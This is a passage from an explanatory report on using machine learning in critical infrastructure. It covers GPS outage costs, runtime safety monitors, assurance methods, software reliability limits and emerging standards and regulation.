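Some of the British figures suggest that resilience can keep up with growing dependence on satellite navigation. Between the 2017 and 2021 estimates, wider use of satellite navigation added £1,174 million to the expected loss, while better backup clocks and other protections removed £1,171 million. Flytkjær and Sabri also say that smaller disruptions are more plausible than a national outage. They estimate that a spoofing attack on the M25 motorway near Heathrow would cost £1.28 million. A day of jamming around the port of Dover could be much more expensive, affecting up to £334 million of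 goods and leaving more than 850 lorries in a queue over 10 km long.

Actual disruptions can be milder still. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) examined interference with satellite navigation at two major American airports. Delays, diversions and cancellations were close to the annual average and did not differ significantly from the previous week.

### Whether a national backup is worth the money

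In a 2021 analysis, the RAND Corporation questioned the value of a national GPS backup, partly because many users already had alternatives or could adapt. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* concludes nearly the opposite, that a loss of $1 billion a day far outweighs the cost of backups.

Both positions can be reasonable, depending partly on how likely an outage is. Suppose a 30-day outage would cost $30 billion and a backup would prevent half of that. If the chance of such an outage is one in 1,000 each year, the backup saves an average of $15 million a year. If the chance is one in 100, it saves $150 million. A backup costing $50 million a year would be a good investment only in the second case. O'Connor and colleagues say it is unknown whether a solar storm or an attack could cause an outage lasting 30 days, so their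 estimate is not enough to determine whether a backup is worth the money.

If the decision is left to individual companies, they may buy too little resilient timing. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of a market failure, because users' incentives to buy it did not reflect the wider economic damage from a disruption. A telephone company, for example, may have little reason to pay to prevent losses that an outage would impose on its customers.

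### Evidence that automation improves reliability

Much of the automation in power grids exists to contain faults. Suppose a fault halfway along a power line cuts off 1,000 customers and takes two hours to repair. If all wait for the repair, they lose 2,000 customer-hours of supply. If automatic switches isolate the damaged half and reconnect the other 500 customers through a neighbouring line within a minute, the loss falls to about 1,008 customer-hours.

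American utilities that installed such switches have reported fewer and shorter interruptions. This is reasonably good evidence that the switches help with routine local faults, although milder weather or other improvements to the network could also explain some of the change. It is much weaker evidence about rare, widespread failures.

O'Connor and colleagues estimated that GPS brought the American electricity sector $15.7 billion in reliability and efficiency benefits up to 2017. However, they compared GPS with older sources of time, not automated grids with manual ones, and they estimated economic value instead of counting outages avoided. Korkali and colleagues did compare simulated grids with and without coordinated emergency control, but they assumed that the controller works correctly.

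Simply counting failures cannot show that automation prevents more of them than it causes. Investigators can study a blackout that automation made worse, but a cascade that a relay stopped early may look like a minor fault. The evidence here also concerns conventional automation. Switches that follow written rules have a good record partly because engineers can test those rules, and engineers would need separate evidence that a learned controller is reliable.

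### A simultaneous loss has not yet happened

Those who expect wide failures reply that local disruptions leave other systems available to help. In July 2019, Galileo lost all its services except search and rescue for about a week, but GPS still worked, and almost all satellite navigation receivers could use it. The outage showed that one constellation can cover for another, not what would happen if both failed.

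The lack of a long national GPS outage is also weaker evidence than it may seem. GPS became fully operational in 1995. If the chance of a month-long national loss were 1% a year, there would be a 73% chance of going 31 years without one. Even if the annual risk were 9%, there would be about a 5% chance of having no such loss in that time.

The cost estimates cannot fill this gap because they largely assume that failures stay separate. Flytkjær and Sabri treat the outage as a standalone event in which backups work as planned. They accepted industry experts' accounts of resilience and warn that this may make the results too optimistic. They also cite an earlier Royal Academy of Engineering finding that backups were "often absent, inadequately exercised or inadequately maintained". A severe solar storm could damage the power supply and other satellite services while disrupting navigation.

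The American estimate has a similar gap. O'Connor and colleagues expected a 30-day outage to cause at least a major degradation of mobile phone service. Delivery companies need that service to send instructions to drivers, but the $4.1 billion estimate for vehicle fleets leaves out the effect of losing it.

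## The case for using machine learning inside engineered limits

Engineers cannot check a neural network rule by rule, as they can an automatic switch, and it can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. Safety engineers who support machine learning therefore propose verifying the equipment around the learned component. If a simple, well-tested device can always stop the component from doing harm, nobody has to understand everything that happens inside it.

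*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) sets out this argument in detail. Designers of commercial aircraft must show that they have dealt with any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, but learned controllers are often too complex for anyone to prove that directly. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions.

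### Assurance cases and the AMLAS method

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from one broad claim, such as "this tank will not overflow", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by a test result, a calculation or an inspection. A regulator can then see which claims fail if an assumption is wrong.

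The best-known method for learned components comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, and illustrate several of them with a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians:

1. Scope: Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide what the learned component must do to control them. For example, it must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The requirement can be less strict if a conventional component or a person provides a backup.
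2. Requirements: They translate this into something they can measure in the model's output. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian might have to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person.
3. Data: Developers specify what data the model needs, collect it and check it against the specification. They keep some of it aside for verification.
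4. Training: They train the model, test it and revise it.
5. Verification: People independent of the development team check the model against each requirement, using the data set aside, mathematical proof or both.
6. Deployment: Engineers install the model in the real system, test the combination and monitor it in use.

Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, a model that misses pedestrians at dusk may need new data or a narrower requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a learned component in an emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process.

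Mathematical proof is the most rigorous form of verification, but it may establish less than the operator needs to know. Hawkins and colleagues describe how researchers used proof software to check that a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions gave consistent alerts. For a camera, a proof might show that the model's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but that gives little idea of how the model will perform in rain.

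AMLAS also takes the wider system's safety requirements as given, so even a perfect safety case for the learned component is of little use if those requirements are wrong. It mainly covers models trained in advance on labelled examples, so it suits a demand forecast better than a pump controller that learns by trial and error. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. An engineer who doubts that anyone can establish these well enough needs protection that works even when the model is wrong.

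### How a monitor takes over

Runtime assurance provides that protection while the system is operating. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the equipment, and a simple monitor can hand control to a verified backup. The cycle repeats many times a minute or a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the system within its limits if the command went ahead.
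3. If so, the command passes through unchanged.
4. If not, a switch disconnects the complex controller and the backup takes over.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but the complex controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change the controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller, even with a monitor.

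*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits Simplex with formalising the idea. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) presents a newer variant and cites several earlier ones, including a "neural" and a "black-box" version. In 2017, ASTM International, an American standards organisation, published F3269, a standard practice for such monitors in aviation. It first covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft.

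The monitor has to act before the system reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can now prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish between the states that the rules allow and the smaller set of safe states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. For a car that can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from the wall, the highest safe speed is

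v = √(2ad)

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 25 metres if it is travelling at 20 metres per second or less. At 25 metres per second, it would need 39 metres.

Engineers can calculate the boundary of the safe states in advance, or have the monitor simulate the backup's response each time it checks. Simulation works better when conditions change, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

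Designers also have to decide when the monitor should return control to the machine-learning controller. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch back and forth and wear out the equipment. Many designs therefore keep the backup in charge until the system is well clear of the limit or a person has approved the change. Others avoid abrupt switching by changing each command only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

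The backup also needs a safe state to bring the system to. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a power grid cannot pause because supply has to match demand continuously. Its backup would have to be a conventional controller capable of running the grid.

A system can fail at its task even when its safety monitor works perfectly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that most monitors protect against immediate dangers such as collisions but do not check whether a vehicle can still complete its route. Similarly, a monitor on a water tank could prevent every overflow while the learned controller left the town short of water each evening.

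### A tank with a false level reading

Suppose a learned controller decides when to fill a water tank. With the inlet valve open, the water rises 2 cm a minute. The valve takes five minutes to close, and for safety the engineers assume that water enters at the full rate until it has shut. The level sensor can be wrong by up to 2 cm. The monitor must therefore start closing the valve at a reading of

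(2 cm per minute × 5 minutes) + 2 cm = 12 cm

below the limit. The monitor needs only to compare the reading with a fixed number, which engineers can test exhaustively. It works in the same way whatever the learned controller does, provided that the controller cannot override it.

Now suppose the sensor reads 15 cm too low because of a fault or an attack. When the reading reaches 12 cm below the limit, the water is already 3 cm above it. The water rises another 10 cm while the valve closes, ending 13 cm above the limit.

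| Condition of the level sensor | True level when the monitor acts | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 12 cm below the limit | 2 cm below |
| Reads 2 cm high | 14 cm below | 4 cm below |
| Reads 2 cm low | 10 cm below | At the limit |
| Reads 15 cm low | 3 cm above | 13 cm above |
| Stuck at 40 cm below the limit | The monitor never acts | The tank keeps filling |

The monitor, the valve and the backup all work as designed in every row. The guarantee depends on an accurate level measurement, so an attacker who can falsify that measurement doesn't need to interfere with the learned controller. But if the sensor stops sending readings, the monitor can close the valve.

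The guarantee also depends on the assumed fill rate. If a storm doubled it to 4 cm a minute, the water would rise 20 cm while the valve closed, and the tank would end up 8 cm over even with an accurate sensor. Hobbs and colleagues point out more generally that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system differs too much from the model.

An assurance case for the tank would therefore need evidence that the valve closes within five minutes, the inflow never exceeds 2 cm a minute and the sensor stays accurate to within 2 cm. The only software claim it would need to support is that the monitor compares the numbers correctly.

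### Results from a monitor in service

The best record of a deployed monitor comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts an aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot fainted in a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

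Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, then carried by more than 600 F-16s, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Both organisations helped develop Auto GCAS and so have an interest in its success, but a recovery close to the ground while the pilot is unconscious is fairly strong evidence that the system prevented a crash.

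These results support pairing a simple monitor with a controller that nobody can verify, but the controller in this case is a human pilot. No comparable count seems to exist for a learned controller in a power grid or waterworks, partly because so few operators let AI control equipment in real time, as Verdantix found.

The designers worked hard to avoid false alarms. They measured when pilots diving towards the ground would choose to pull up, and aimed for Auto GCAS to act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. A waterworks could have the same problem. If the engineers raised the margin on the tank from 12 cm to 30 cm, the monitor would tolerate a much larger sensor error, but it would also interrupt normal filling more often, and staff might look for a way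 to bypass it.

Auto GCAS also depends on outside data. AFRL states that it relies on GPS as well as the terrain map. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the design requirements forbid an automatic recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. This avoids a dangerous manoeuvre based on bad data, but it also means that losing an input can remove the protection.

Auto GCAS protection may disappear when the pilot needs it most. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot in Michigan lost satellite tracking soon after taking off at night, tried to fix the problem, became disoriented in cloud and crashed. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* lists the degraded GPS and the pilot's fixation on a minor fault as contributing factors. It does not mention Auto GCAS, so the crash is not evidence that the system failed, but it does show that losing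 one input can distract the operator while depriving automatic equipment of data.

### Checking one sensor against another

The monitor depends on its measurements, so engineers check those too. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple methods. A component can send a regular "heartbeat" signal, so that a missing signal reveals a failure, and software can reject values outside a reasonable range. Neither would catch the false reading in the tank, because the sensor is still sending signals and a level 15 cm lower is within that range.

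A plausibility check compares a sensor's reading with a different physical quantity. Suppose a water tank has an area of 50 square metres, with 5 cubic metres entering each minute and 4 leaving. The extra cubic metre should raise the level by 2 cm a minute, or 20 cm in ten minutes. If the sensor shows a rise of only 5 cm in that time, then 7.5 cubic metres are unaccounted for, and either the tank has a serious leak or one of the instruments is wrong.

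This works well for a sudden error. If each flow meter is accurate to 1%, their combined error is at most 0.09 cubic metres a minute, or 1.8 cm of water over ten minutes, which is far too little to explain a 15 cm discrepancy. But if the level sensor drifted by 15 cm over five hours, the meter error could reach 54 cm in that time, and the check could miss the drift.

A second water-level sensor of a different kind can catch a slow drift. One sensor might measure the water pressure at the bottom of the tank, while the other times the echo of a sound pulse from the surface. If both are accurate to 2 cm, their readings should never differ by more than 4 cm. If they do, the monitor can't tell from the difference which one is wrong. But by using the higher reading, it can close the valve in time as long as either sensor is accurate.

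Because the monitor uses the higher reading, a sensor that read 15 cm too high would make it close the valve while the water was still 27 cm below the limit. That is harmless if the tank stores rainwater, but it could matter if a town or a fire service depends on the supply. Having two sensors also gives little protection if both readings pass through one controller that an attacker can alter, because the attacker could falsify both.

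Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of camera frames and takes a majority vote over several. If the errors were independent, a vote over five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But in fog, the detector may miss the same person in all five frames, so the vote would miss them too.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

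Even when every sensor is accurate, a learned component can also fail if conditions differ from those in its training data, which engineers call distribution shift. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking statistically whether each input is close to the training data. They also suggest using the model's confidence estimate, where available, although neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong outputs.

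Checking each measurement separately can miss an unusual combination. Consider two pressure gauges at neighbouring pumping stations that normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Let a and b be the two readings, expressed as the number of standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance d, comes from the equation

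d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both gauges read two standard deviations above average, d is about 2, which is unremarkable. If one gauge reads two standard deviations above average and the other reads two below, d is about 9, and the model's training data almost certainly contained no such combination. In both cases, each reading would pass if it were checked on its own.

The engineers then choose a threshold above which the system stops using the model. A low threshold causes frequent false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects one familiar input in a thousand and runs every minute, it will raise about ten false alarms a week.

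Operators also need to decide what happens when conditions fall outside a system's limits. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight. When a sensor shows that the light has fallen below a set level, the car returns control to the driver. A waterworks could similarly return to a conventional forecast or a fixed filling schedule.

This method detects unusual readings, whether or not they are false. It might reject an accurate reading from a record heatwave, but would probably accept a level that is 15 cm too low, because a careful attacker can send readings that look like a normal day. Plausibility checks and tests for unfamiliar inputs therefore protect against different problems, and an operator needs both.

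### Trial operation and rollback

Operators can limit the remaining risk by giving a learned component control gradually. In a shadow deployment, the new system receives live data and proposes commands while an established system runs the equipment, so engineers can compare the two without risking an overflow. Next, the component can advise staff. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hospital that tries out an eye-disease system for six months while clinicians make every diagnosis. A waterworks might then let the component control one small tank within a narrow range of water levels.

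A shadow trial cannot fully test the new controller, because the controller's commands have no effect. If the controller would have filled the tank earlier, engineers can only estimate what the level and pressure would have been an hour later. A trial of a few months may also not include a severe storm or satellite outage, so engineers have to simulate those conditions.

The two methods treat updates differently. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update to the learned component. Hobbs and colleagues list as an advantage of runtime assurance that a new controller needs no new safety verification. Both can be right about the tank, because the proof that the monitor prevents overflow still holds after an update, but only new tests can show that the updated controller will keep the town supplied.

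Staged updates also reduce the common-mode risk that Thapa and colleagues associate with shared models. If a company with 100 tanks updates one and waits a week, a fault that appears within that week affects one tank instead of all 100. The benefit disappears if the fault stays hidden until a rare event, or if a supplier updates every customer at once.

Rollback means returning to the previous version of a model when the new one performs badly. To do this quickly, an operator needs to keep the old model and its settings, and to agree in advance what will trigger the switch, such as more than three interventions by the monitor in a day. Rollback cannot recover water already wasted. If conditions have changed since the old version was trained, it may do no better. An operator who uses a supplier's model over the internet may have no old version to restore.

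### What technical standards ask for

Standards committees have adopted many of these ideas, but most of the relevant documents are still drafts or guidance.

In general industry, the main document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. Functional safety is the field concerned with protective equipment that has to work when something goes wrong. TR 5469 covers AI used inside a protective function, AI controlling equipment that a conventional protective function guards, and AI used to design protective functions. The tank monitor belongs to the second group. The document offers guidance and imposes no requirements, according to *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a page from the certification company Nemko.

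Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024 and closed comments on a committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. None of the three parts appears to have been published since.

Machine learning is particularly difficult to use in aviation because the industry's software standards expect developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes learned functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, has worked on the problem since 2019. Its draft standard is ARP6983/ED-324.

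EUROCAE opened the draft for public comment in August 2025. Committee slides from that month gave a publication target of June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed 31 December 2026. Neither organisation appears to have announced publication by early October 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists two recent proposals: detailed specifications for trustworthy AI from November 2025 and a third issue of its technical guidance from June 2026. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second set of proposals, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

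Like the engineers, EASA would match the amount of evidence to the risk and to how far people rely on the AI. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool must be qualified to a level that reflects the risk.

UL 4600 is already a finished standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the current edition, which requires a safety case, another name for an assurance case. That edition also has sections on sensors and on faults and hazards, both of which UL revised in the second edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022).

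| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Treatment of lost or false inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Guidance only, so it cannot require a test |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | No requirement in force |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Apparently still a draft | No requirement in force |
| EASA's specifications for AI | Proposed in November 2025 | EASA suggests that regulators ask for evidence on abnormal conditions |
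| UL 4600 | Third edition, published in March 2023 | The safety case has to address faults and sensors; UL's public summaries mention no set test |

None of these documents clearly requires a developer to cut off or falsify an input and record how the system responds. AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, comes closer. It requires that engineers "shall consider erroneous inputs to the model", including those from an attacker, and document them. It also requires the system to remain acceptably safe when the model gives the wrong outputs that engineers have predicted. But AMLAS is voluntary guidance and leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

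Engineers could test the tank by disconnecting the level sensor, freezing its reading and then making it read 15 cm low, with the learned controller running each time. Disconnecting the sensor should close the valve. The other two tests would show whether the plausibility checks work, because the monitor alone would let the tank overflow.

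## The case for keeping machine learning advisory

Some engineers and security agencies would use machine learning to forecast, detect faults and recommend actions, but would leave most decisions about equipment to a person or a conventional controller. Their main argument is that nobody can run a complex program for long enough to show that it almost never fails, so nobody should rely on it alone to prevent accidents. They also worry that an automated system could do a lot of damage before staff notice a mistake.

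Few proponents of keeping machine learning advisory want to ban it. Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions and few connections to other systems, its actions can be undone, and a person must approve certain steps. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) firmly opposes using language models for safety decisions but accepts small predictive models inside local controllers. The two papers that supply the statistical argument date from 1993 and concern complex software in general, not machine learning.

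### What failure-free hours can show

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence engineers can take from a long test without a failure. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied the same problem. Suppose a controller fails at random, on average once in N hours. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

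e^(−T/N)

To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in N hours, engineers need to run it for about 3N hours without a failure. A controller that fails once every N hours on average would have only about a 5% chance (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05) of passing that test.

| Failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
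| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| One in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The last row is the standard for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. The target is not absurd, because even at this rate, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

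Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. For engineers who know nothing else about a program, the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Engineers can claim higher reliability if they have other evidence, such as a development method that has worked before, but this helps less than they might expect. By a similar calculation, a method that has succeeded all ten times it was used has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will miss its target.

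Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Many infrastructure decisions need much less reliability than the aviation standard requires. If a waterworks wanted a learned controller to cause fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, it could demonstrate this by testing ten copies for about four months.

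Slow systems are also easier to test, because a simulator can run through their decisions faster than they occur in reality. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take, on average, to produce one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during ten hours. It would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and is tested at normal speed, but 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They set slow systems aside because their subject was real-time software, but a daily generation schedule is much closer to the one-input-a-day case.

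Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Engineers then have to ask whether the simulator is realistic and whether they can trust the software that marks each answer right or wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a numerical limit for all software, and called the idea of such a limit absurd.

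### Why past hours may be weak evidence

A measured failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Distribution shift creates this problem for a learned component even if it stays at one site, because the weather, the equipment and customers' habits change.

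Suppose a learned grid controller fails once in a million hours in ordinary weather and once in 100 hours in extreme heat. If extreme heat makes up 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, the controller fails once in 91,000 hours on average. That is eleven times the rate engineers would infer from a trial in mild years. The failures would also tend to come when electricity demand was high and the grid had little spare capacity.

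Updates weaken the evidence further. If an operator retrains a model every month, each version runs for about 730 hours. By the rule above, that long without a failure shows only that failures are rarer than about one in 240 hours, unless engineers have good reason to believe the new version behaves like the old one. Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program.

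These calculations also assume that difficult inputs arrive by chance, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against an attacker who chooses them.

Nobody has shown that control-room staff meet such standards either. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk by taking over work in which people often make mistakes, and give robotic surgery as an example. The limits of testing are therefore a good reason to doubt strong claims about a learned controller, but operators would need a separate comparison to tell whether a person would do the job more safely.

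### How much engineered limits help

Supporters of runtime assurance reply that engineers do not have to prove the learned component safe if a simple monitor can overrule it. Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to block one dangerous command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once every 10 million hours.

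Testing the whole system to that standard would take 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. Testing the two parts separately would require about 3,000 hours for the controller and about 30,000 simulated dangerous commands for the monitor. The monitor's test could take a few days, since engineers can generate the commands as fast as the monitor can process them.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion. They recommended putting safety functions in separate, simple systems and making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. They cited a British nuclear guideline that barred engineers from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Under that limit, plants have to add other protection to meet any stricter target. The 1993 argument is therefore a strong one against relying on a learned controller alone, but a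 much weaker one against using a learned controller with a good monitor.

As with the water tank, a false reading that reaches both the controller and the monitor would invalidate this calculation. The case for advisory use is strongest where an experienced operator is the only independent check on the measurements, or where the monitor has no safe backup to switch to.

### What the security agencies recommend

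The most authoritative statement of the cautious view comes from nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led the work, and the group published its guidance on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

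1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers secure it and what staff need to know.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task at all, or whether an established technology would do.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing away from live equipment.
4. Build in human oversight and failsafes.

CISA and its partners warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. They add that because language models can invent plausible but false information, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property. The warning about language models does not rule out using one to summarise maintenance records, or using other kinds of machine learning in other roles.

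The agencies tell operators to "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. They cite safety and the risk that AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring a person in. This is less strict than requiring a person to approve every command.

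The agencies do not want a ban, as their list of uses shows. It includes controllers that run small, pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads and keep equipment in a known safe state. It also includes models further from the equipment that predict maintenance needs or advise operators. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in business systems, perhaps on data exported from the control network.

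Several of the recommendations concern what happens when the AI fails:

- **Fallback:** Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the change.
- **Isolation:** The control network should send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in.
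- **Records:** Logs should show the AI's inputs and outputs, and distinguish its actions from those of staff and other machines.
- **Suppliers:** Contracts should reveal where a product contains AI and let the operator switch those features off.

The fallback rule would help if an input were lost, provided the conventional controller did not also need that input, but a false input might never trigger the fallback. The agencies partly address this by recommending that staff learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear.

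They also recognise that purely advisory systems can cause trouble, and warn operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps, one of which is about to fail. If the model detects 99% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Staff may start to ignore the model, or shut down working pumps.

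The agencies advise operators to keep updating their models with new data to improve accuracy. This is a sensible response to changing conditions, but it is in tension with the argument from testing, because every update makes the hours already logged less relevant. The agencies also want operators to validate models in simulation before deployment, which helps only as far as the simulation is realistic.

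### Nuclear regulators and NIST

Nuclear power has unusually strict targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England had to have no more than a one in ten million chance of failing each time it was needed. For a later British design, the UK EPR, the target was one in a billion. Both targets are far stricter than the one in 10,000 that the old guideline allowed for software.

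The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. The document sets out high-level principles and does not replace each country's licensing rules.

Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a "profile" adapting its voluntary AI risk management framework for use across critical infrastructure, including operational technology. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reported that the note's examples include optimisation systems that "degrade gracefully under adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors", so NIST seems to expect some AI systems to do more than advise.

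The note dates from 7 April 2026. In June, NIST still described the profile as future work on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and said it was also revising the framework.

### The EU AI Act and safety components

The European Union has gone further and written duties into law through its AI Act, which places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A billing assistant would not qualify merely because a water company uses it.

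The Act's introductory text describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in data centres as examples, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the term in more detail. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a system can qualify either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, nevertheless calls the category a narrow gateway, because a system must meet several conditions at once.

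Under this reading, whether a system is high-risk does not depend on whether it advises or controls. A model that only warns staff about dangerous water pressure could qualify because of its purpose. A learned controller that fills a tank could qualify if its failure might cause a flood, but probably would not if the worst it could do was waste electricity. The guidelines will not conclusively settle these difficult judgements. The European Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

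High-risk status brings three duties that bear directly on lost or false inputs:

- **Risk management:** The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the system. This continues throughout the system's life.
- **Human oversight:** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to do this.
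- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** The system must cope with errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups or failsafe plans. It also needs protection against attackers who corrupt its training data or feed it misleading inputs.

The Act matches oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so a person does not have to approve every action, and a learned component may control equipment if the provider can meet the other duties. The robustness duty is stricter than anything in the voluntary guidance, but it does not prescribe a particular test, such as disconnecting a sensor or falsifying its reading.

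These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald says the main obligations are otherwise unchanged.

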